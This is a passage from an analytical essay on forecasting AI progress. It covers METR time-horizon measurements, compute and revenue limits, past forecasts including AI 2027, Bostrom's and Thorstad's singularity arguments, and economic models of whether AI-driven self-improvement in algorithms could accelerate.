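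Money is the most obvious limit. A company that spends $10 billion on chips this year and multiplies that amount by 2.5 every year would be spending nearly $1 trillion a year in five years and about $95 trillion a year in ten, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that money will become a constraint after 2030, when further growth would cost trillions of dollars. Electricity is a similar problem. If computing per watt improves as fast as computing per dollar, a data centre that draws one gigawatt today would have to be replaced in five years by one that draws almost 100, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States.

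There was already some sign of scarcity in spring 2026. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Genewein and colleagues still think growth might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. If spending then stopped rising, better chips and algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, as long as they kept improving at their old rates.

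More compute does not increase ability at any fixed rate. Suppose ability rises by one unit whenever effective compute grows tenfold. If effective compute grows 10 times a year, ability rises by one unit a year, and if it grows 4.5 times a year, ability rises by one unit every 18 months. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, growth of 10 times a year in compute makes ability grow tenfold every year too. Genewein and colleagues think either relationship, or anything in between, is possible.

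### How METR measures the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can do rather than the resources used to build it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

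chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes when it came out. The curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. These figures are averages over very different tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

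METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. For long tasks, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

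### How fast the horizon has grown

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which ran the first ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes in late 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

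A doubling time of *d* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/*d*) each year. Doubling every seven months multiplies it by 3.3 a year, and doubling every four months by 8. The table compares METR's figures with those in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and in a statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
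|---|---|---|
| METR, original trend from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* | 4.3 months (3.7–5.1) | 6.9 times (5.1–9.5) |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024. The two measures move together, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Because ECI points are not equal units, a speed-up in the index is weaker evidence than a speed-up in the horizon, which is measured in hours.

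Whether a speed-up appears can depend on the choice of tests. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, outsiders estimated that its ECI was on trend. But on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably contains more programming and agent tasks, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic's index kept rising quickly, and METR later judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of that acceleration.

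### Why long tasks strain the measure

METR's tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a new employee would be, so someone who knew the software well might finish a two-hour task in far less time.

A good estimate requires some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour long, so easier tasks added almost no information about its limit, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out. Harder tasks were scarce, with only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set taking eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Its interval for Opus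 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a difference of 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update added longer tasks, but these are expensive to build and to time. As tasks get longer, they also become less like the work they are meant to represent. Most projects that take a person months involve colleagues, but METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in its earlier set are self-contained. It is therefore hard to say what an AI with a three-year horizon could do, even if someone could measure that horizon.

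The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, including attempts in which they failed. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

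### The horizon on real work

Naam argues that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI does inside the companies that build it. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an expert may finish in one hour what takes a newcomer ten. The remaining three- to fourfold gap probably reflects how messy real work is.

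Naam also says that the horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports this if agents must succeed 80% of the time, but not if 50% is enough. From March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of METR's type to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation, with only two points for each month, but it suggests that agents were learning to do harder tasks much faster than they were becoming dependable on easy ones. Progress on harder tasks helps a company that can easily check the results, but a company that wants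 to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to be dependable.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Growth that approaches a ceiling often follows an S-curve. If *x* is the quantity, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, then at any moment

growth rate = *r*(1 − *x*/*K*).

While *x* is a tiny fraction of *K*, the expression in brackets is almost 1 and growth is practically exponential. The growth rate has fallen by half when *x* reaches half the ceiling, and it is close to zero when *x* is near the ceiling.

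Suppose time horizons can never exceed one working year, or 2,000 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon would be at 2% of that ceiling, and the doubling time would have risen only from 3.6 months to just under 3.7. Nobody could detect such a change in METR's data. Yet in less than two years, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours and its percentage growth rate would have halved.

METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they are weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

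A trend can also continue after one method stops producing gains, if another takes over. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning. Developers had used little computing power for it before, so they could increase that amount very quickly, but only until it became a large share of their total. The post therefore predicted that doubling times would return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 there was still no sign of this slowdown.

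Others expect the curve to bend upwards. Todd reports a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks has learned most of what it needs to work for several months. If so, each doubling would be easier than the last. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily able to lead a large project for years. METR found that exponential growth fitted models up to March 2025 better than hyperbolic growth did. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that the measurements can't show which curve is right.

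### From a trend to a date

The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows when longer horizons would arrive.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Ten working years | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, every date moves by only one doubling time. The growth rate and the choice of row have much larger effects.

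To turn any of these dates into a forecast of human-level ability at most activities, a forecaster has to assume that a certain horizon on software tasks corresponds to human-level ability at everything else. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons on economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field in which AI's horizon is 100 times shorter, at 24 minutes, would be only two years behind if that horizon also doubled every 3.6 months. If the horizon doubled once a year, it would take another 12 years to reach one working year, and the gap with software would keep widening.

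METR's newest tests give some reason to worry about the slower case. In one test, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Each result is a single measurement, so the tests show a lag but not whether it is growing.

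### Dates from Good to *AI 2027*

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years off. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the Singularity for 2045. He has kept both dates. Most researchers at the time thought these dates were extreme, but many people at the leading AI companies would now consider them late.

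The dates researchers forecast depend heavily on the question they are asked. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is a set of tasks. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

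The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows in 2027. By August 2025, its timeline looked too fast. Commenters on tdo's thread pointed out that the best score on a programming benchmark was about 75%, while the scenario called for 85%. They also noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of that year.

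Fourteen months later, the scenario's accuracy varied by measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam, however, finds that the original scenario overstated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

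Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date later but now again expects the explosion in 2027. The magazine attributes much of the new alarm to METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if that acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how self-improvement works, which we can't determine from past trends.

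### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

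His own forecasts were among the more bullish. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. His forecast for the 80% time horizon was more accurate. He predicted six hours for the end of 2026, which still looked right in October. Most other forecasters had expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

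Only some earlier forecasts were too low. Epoch AI compared median predictions for 2025 with the results and found them mostly accurate. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%. Their prediction for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon was a realistic possibility by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours.

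The misses that Todd counts also have a common cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and his own forecasts were often halfway between. The faster progress lasted, so anyone who had bet on the older trend would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. A dozen misses may therefore come from one mistake. They are still a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume an imminent slowdown, but they are weaker evidence that progress will keep beating expectations, particularly now that forecasters have adjusted.

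Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no big effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. They were too cautious about test scores but about right on the economy, which suggests that better scores change the economy more slowly than a forecaster would guess from the scores alone. Companies may need time to reorganise, or AI may still lack abilities that the tests don't measure. We can't tell which from a record of accurate benchmark forecasts.

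Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers pay only for something they want. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But businesses will pay a great deal for a system that only writes software, so high revenue doesn't require ability at most activities. The leading companies' revenue grew by a factor of 4.7 in 2025, and at that rate $100 billion would exceed the present output of the world economy in less than five years. Growth has to slow before then unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has, which is part of what the forecast was supposed to establish.

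## The self-improvement loop and when it accelerates

AI's help with AI research may compound through a loop. Researchers find a better algorithm, a company uses it to train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps find the next algorithm. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on language models, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

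Such a loop doesn't necessarily lead to runaway improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If a gain of 1% leads to another of 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, the total is about 2%. If every gain leads to another of the same size, the total grows without limit.

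### What Chalmers and Bostrom assume

Chalmers assumes that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to it. If successive generations improved by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability can have very large effects. He says that the mathematician Alan Turing designed a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers adds that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

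Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, split the speed of progress into two quantities:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. If the machine does its own design work, optimisation power can be assumed to be proportional to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then rises at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth. Bostrom also considered recalcitrance that falls as 1/*I*, so that progress gets easier as the machine improves. Intelligence then rises at a rate proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

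Bostrom took the idea of falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, then each doubling took about the same effort as the last but added twice as much capacity.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that growth would then accelerate through many orders of magnitude.

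One objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved less than one. Machines may be better researchers than people, but they will also have to work on the harder problems that remain.

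The same objection undermines Bostrom's use of computing history. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace of improvement only by putting far more money and people into research. Effort was growing rather than constant, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad is right about this, and Bostrom's case for the faster kind of growth loses its main evidence.

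Thorstad also argues that growth in hardware has brought only modest returns. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, yet hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

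This objection is weaker, because it depends on the scale used to measure ability. Every 400 Elo points multiply a chess player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The loop also requires each model to be useful enough in finding the next improvement, not that intelligence keep pace with transistors. But to answer Thorstad, anyone who predicts an explosion from hardware trends has to explain what is supposed to explode.

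Thorstad replies that Turing's case comes from the very beginning of a field, so it shows nothing about later stages, when researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

Fast growth in the past is also a poor guide to future growth. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world's population, which gave an infinite population in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

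### How defenders have replied

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to critics like Thorstad that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change what language models can do quickly enough to matter for safety. This claim is much more modest than Bostrom's, and Thorstad's argument hardly affects it, because he allows that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A loop that made AI research ten times as productive for two years and then stalled would not be a singularity in his sense, but it would leave governments and companies very little time to adjust.

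*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, similarly separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. It also defends the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning.

By default, that model treats doubling effective compute as doubling the number of AI researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that two copies of an AI lack the different training and ideas that two people bring. Davidson's co-author replied with a thought experiment about copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter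 agreed that a couple of extra Avas would each add about as much as the first, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots.

People or machines doing research at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Economists usually account for this with an exponent, λ. Doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Nobody has measured λ for large numbers of AI researchers.

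### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by starting from algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. By their figures, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to predict text as well as the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They then ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

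The answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Efficiency accelerates by itself if

*s* + *a* × *c* > 1.

The left-hand side is the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to the existing level of efficiency. Its terms are:

- *s*, the direct effect of past progress on new progress. If efficiency is 1% higher and AI gives no extra help, the rate of new improvements changes by *s*%. A value below 1 means that proportional gains become harder to find.
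- *a*, the usefulness of AI in research. If AI is 1% more capable, the rate of new improvements rises by *a*%.
- *c*, the effect of efficiency on capability. If algorithms are 1% more efficient, AI trained on the same chips is *c*% more capable.

The product *a* × *c* is the strength of the loop from algorithms to AI and back. If *s* is 0.3, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, then *s* + *a* × *c* is 0.8, and progress slows down in percentage terms. If AI becomes a better researcher and *a* rises to 0.9, the sum is 1.2, and progress speeds up.

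The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is new improvements divided by the existing level. When the level rises by 1%, new improvements must rise by more than 1% for the growth rate to go up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, and steady growth has needed a growing number of researchers. An explosion in AI would therefore have to come from *a* × *c*.

Good's intelligence explosion therefore wouldn't automatically follow once machines could design machines. Even if AI did all the work of AI research, progress could still slow down if each round of improvements made the next one hard enough to find.

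### Why early data barely separate the cases

Suppose efficiency starts at *A* = 1 and rises at a rate of *A*^*e* per year, where *e* is the total elasticity. All three cases below begin with the same growth rate.

| Years | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With *e* = 0.8, the formula is (1 + 0.2*t*)⁵; with *e* = 1, it is the ordinary exponential; and with *e* = 1.2, it is 1/(1 − 0.2*t*)⁵, which becomes infinite after five years because the denominator reaches zero. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves more generally that growth proportional to a power of the current level becomes infinite in finite time only if the power is greater than 1.

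After one year, the explosive case is only about 23% ahead of the one that is slowing down. Researchers can't measure efficiency nearly precisely enough to detect that difference. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on the size of the models and on how much of the training process each estimate covers. The difference would become obvious around the third year, when the explosive case would have only two years left to run.

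The table also shows why the threshold of *e* = 1 can mislead. A loop with *e* = 0.8 is "fizzling out" in the economists' sense, yet it multiplies efficiency by 32 in five years with no new staff or chips. A loop with *e* above 1 can still take decades to explode. From the same starting point, efficiency reaches infinity after 1/(*e* − 1) years, which is 20 years if *e* is 1.05 and 100 years if it is 1.01. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance amounts to *e* = 2, which would reach infinity in one year. Chalmers's thesis amounts to *e* = 1 if every generation takes the same time to build, and to a higher *e* if faster machines build their successors sooner.

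No real quantity will become infinite, so *e* must fall at some point. Whether that happens after a tenfold gain or a billionfold one matters much more than the mathematical singularity.

### How bottlenecks limit the loop

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A 100-day project would then take 10 days for the unchanged part and 0.9 days for the rest, so it would finish about 9 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 10 times, which is the limit Thorstad gives for an algorithm when one tenth of it can't run faster. Extending AI's help to more of the work makes a bigger difference than making the AI faster. If AI sped up 99% of the work a hundredfold, the project would take about two days.

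This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same proportions of each kind of work. In practice, researchers can change the proportions. A team that can program with almost no effort might try ten rough versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if the proportions are fixed, below 1 if the inputs are complements, which mostly have to be used together, and above 1 if they are substitutes.

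Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how much σ matters when people still have to do some research tasks. If unlimited AI labour is available for the other tasks, research output can rise at most by a factor of

(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When people have to do 10% of the tasks, a fixed recipe gives the familiar limit of 10. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370. There is still a limit, but "AI can't do everything" is a much weaker objection than it would be with a fixed recipe.

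Tadepalli also argues that AI's capability and efficiency have to improve together. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, there are more and more AI workers, but they have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Simpler growth models leave this out because they treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

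In Tadepalli's model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always keep some of the tasks, but progress can accelerate as long as their share shrinks fast enough and efficiency also rises fast enough. But the model leaves out the computing power researchers need for training and experiments, which may be the tightest bottleneck.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might have more ideas than they could test. But they might also design each experiment more carefully, choose more promising ideas and learn more from small trials.

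Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily companies can replace people with computing power, the more their computing per employee should have grown. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. That would make thinking and computing power good substitutes.

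The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments on nearly full-sized models instead of raw computing power. Chips became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a fixed recipe. If σ is zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

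The choice between these estimates nearly decides whether better software alone could cause an explosion. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, the conditions are:

| Thinking and computing power are | Explosive growth requires |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | *s* + λ > 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | *s* > 1 |

With *s* = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, software progress would explode if research compute and cognitive labor are substitutes, but could not if they are complements. If *s* were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

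Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report that fully automating AI research could well set off a software explosion. Their test counts how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, each doubling in efficiency comes faster than the last. This condition is equivalent to *s* + λ > 1, so it is the right test only if thinking can substitute for experiments. Even then, the result is uncertain, because Tadepalli estimates the corresponding figure at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

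We can't tell from the data which estimate of σ to believe. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Getting that fraction wrong would do no harm if the true fraction were constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate based on full-sized experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of such experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, or at least ask managers whether they would make more progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

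The deciding factor may be how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-sized test. Whitfill and Wu's formula treats researchers' skill at such predictions as constant. If AI were much better at them than people, the same chips would in effect yield more experiments, and they would limit progress less than the estimate near zero implies.

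### Growth spurts

Acceleration can also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each cost $50, and AI improves only one of them. When that step becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $55, so overall efficiency rises by 82%. When it becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total is $50.50, and further progress on that step can save at most another 50 cents. Someone who saw only the early gains might mistake them for the start of an explosion.

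Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the small programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its theoretical speed, they can become at most twice as fast. AI will probably help most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. It is likely to help less with designing new kinds of network, because testing them is expensive.

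A different limit would apply if better algorithms need bigger computers. Some evidence suggests that past algorithmic improvements worked much better in large models than in small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect. Past improvements may instead have favored large models because researchers, whose computers kept growing, looked for algorithms suited to such models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

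Computing power won't stay fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to the software loop, or even accelerate progress without it. But the economic loop is slower, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, which other people can block. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

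Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the size of any software explosion as depending partly on how far today's software is from the best possible. We can't infer that distance from an *e* above 1 at the start.

### Acceleration in AI research alone

The loop only requires AI to be good at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to AI research, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value in general. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for accelerating efficiency. An AI that designed excellent training methods could keep the loop going just as well without being able to run a restaurant or comfort a patient.

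Chalmers's distinction between G and H is an early version of the same idea, and his argument works even with a weak link between them, provided that H keeps rising with G. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a link that weakens as AI improves. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the condition is

*s* + *a* × *c* + *d* > 1,

where *c* now refers to narrow capabilities. The new term *d* describes how the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities changes. If *d* is −0.3, that effect becomes 0.3% weaker for every 1% rise in efficiency.

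Suppose the first three terms add up to 1.2 and *d* is −0.3. The total is 0.9, so AI research accelerates while broad progress slows. If a 1% rise in efficiency initially raises broad capabilities by 1%, those capabilities can never exceed about 28 times their original level, however much efficiency rises. A 28-fold gain in the economic value of AI would be enormous, but not an explosion. Chalmers's argument has to rule out this kind of link between efficiency and broad capabilities.

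Cunningham and colleagues guess that *d* is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. This is reasonable evidence about the abilities that benchmarks measure but poor evidence about other abilities, since benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to mark. A shortage of data on messier work, such as managing a team, could make *d* negative without affecting the index.

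An accelerating loop would therefore not turn narrow gains into general ability by itself. It could do so indirectly if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after release. Cunningham and colleagues mention both possibilities, and either would help with nearly every skill. Such a discovery might come from a system optimizing only for a higher benchmark score. But it might require judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, which current agents lack. In that case, the loop could keep making today's methods more efficient without finding better ones.

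Cheaper training would also give limited help to developers who add skills one at a time. Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model a new kind of office work, with $900,000 going to experts who design and mark the practice tasks and $100,000 to computing. If the loop made computing free, the skill would still cost $900,000. The price would fall much further only if AI could also do the experts' work, and that is hardest in fields where nobody has a reliable way to check the results.

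For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect this mainly in software, games, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results. AI might then solve old mathematical puzzles and help discover new materials while progress in less self-contained fields remained slow.

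## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

AI now does much of the work of building AI, but estimates of its effect vary widely depending on how much of that work they cover. Anthropic's models can make a small training program about 50 times faster. Staff with access to the company's best internal model say they are 12 times as productive, and the company as a whole seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures can be compatible, because a large speedup in one step produces a much smaller speedup overall if the other steps take as long as before.

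### Programs that improve AI software

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent, proposes changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the versions that score best. It made a kernel, a small program that multiplies tables of numbers, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Those two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so this was one complete turn of the self-improvement loop, though the gain was very small.

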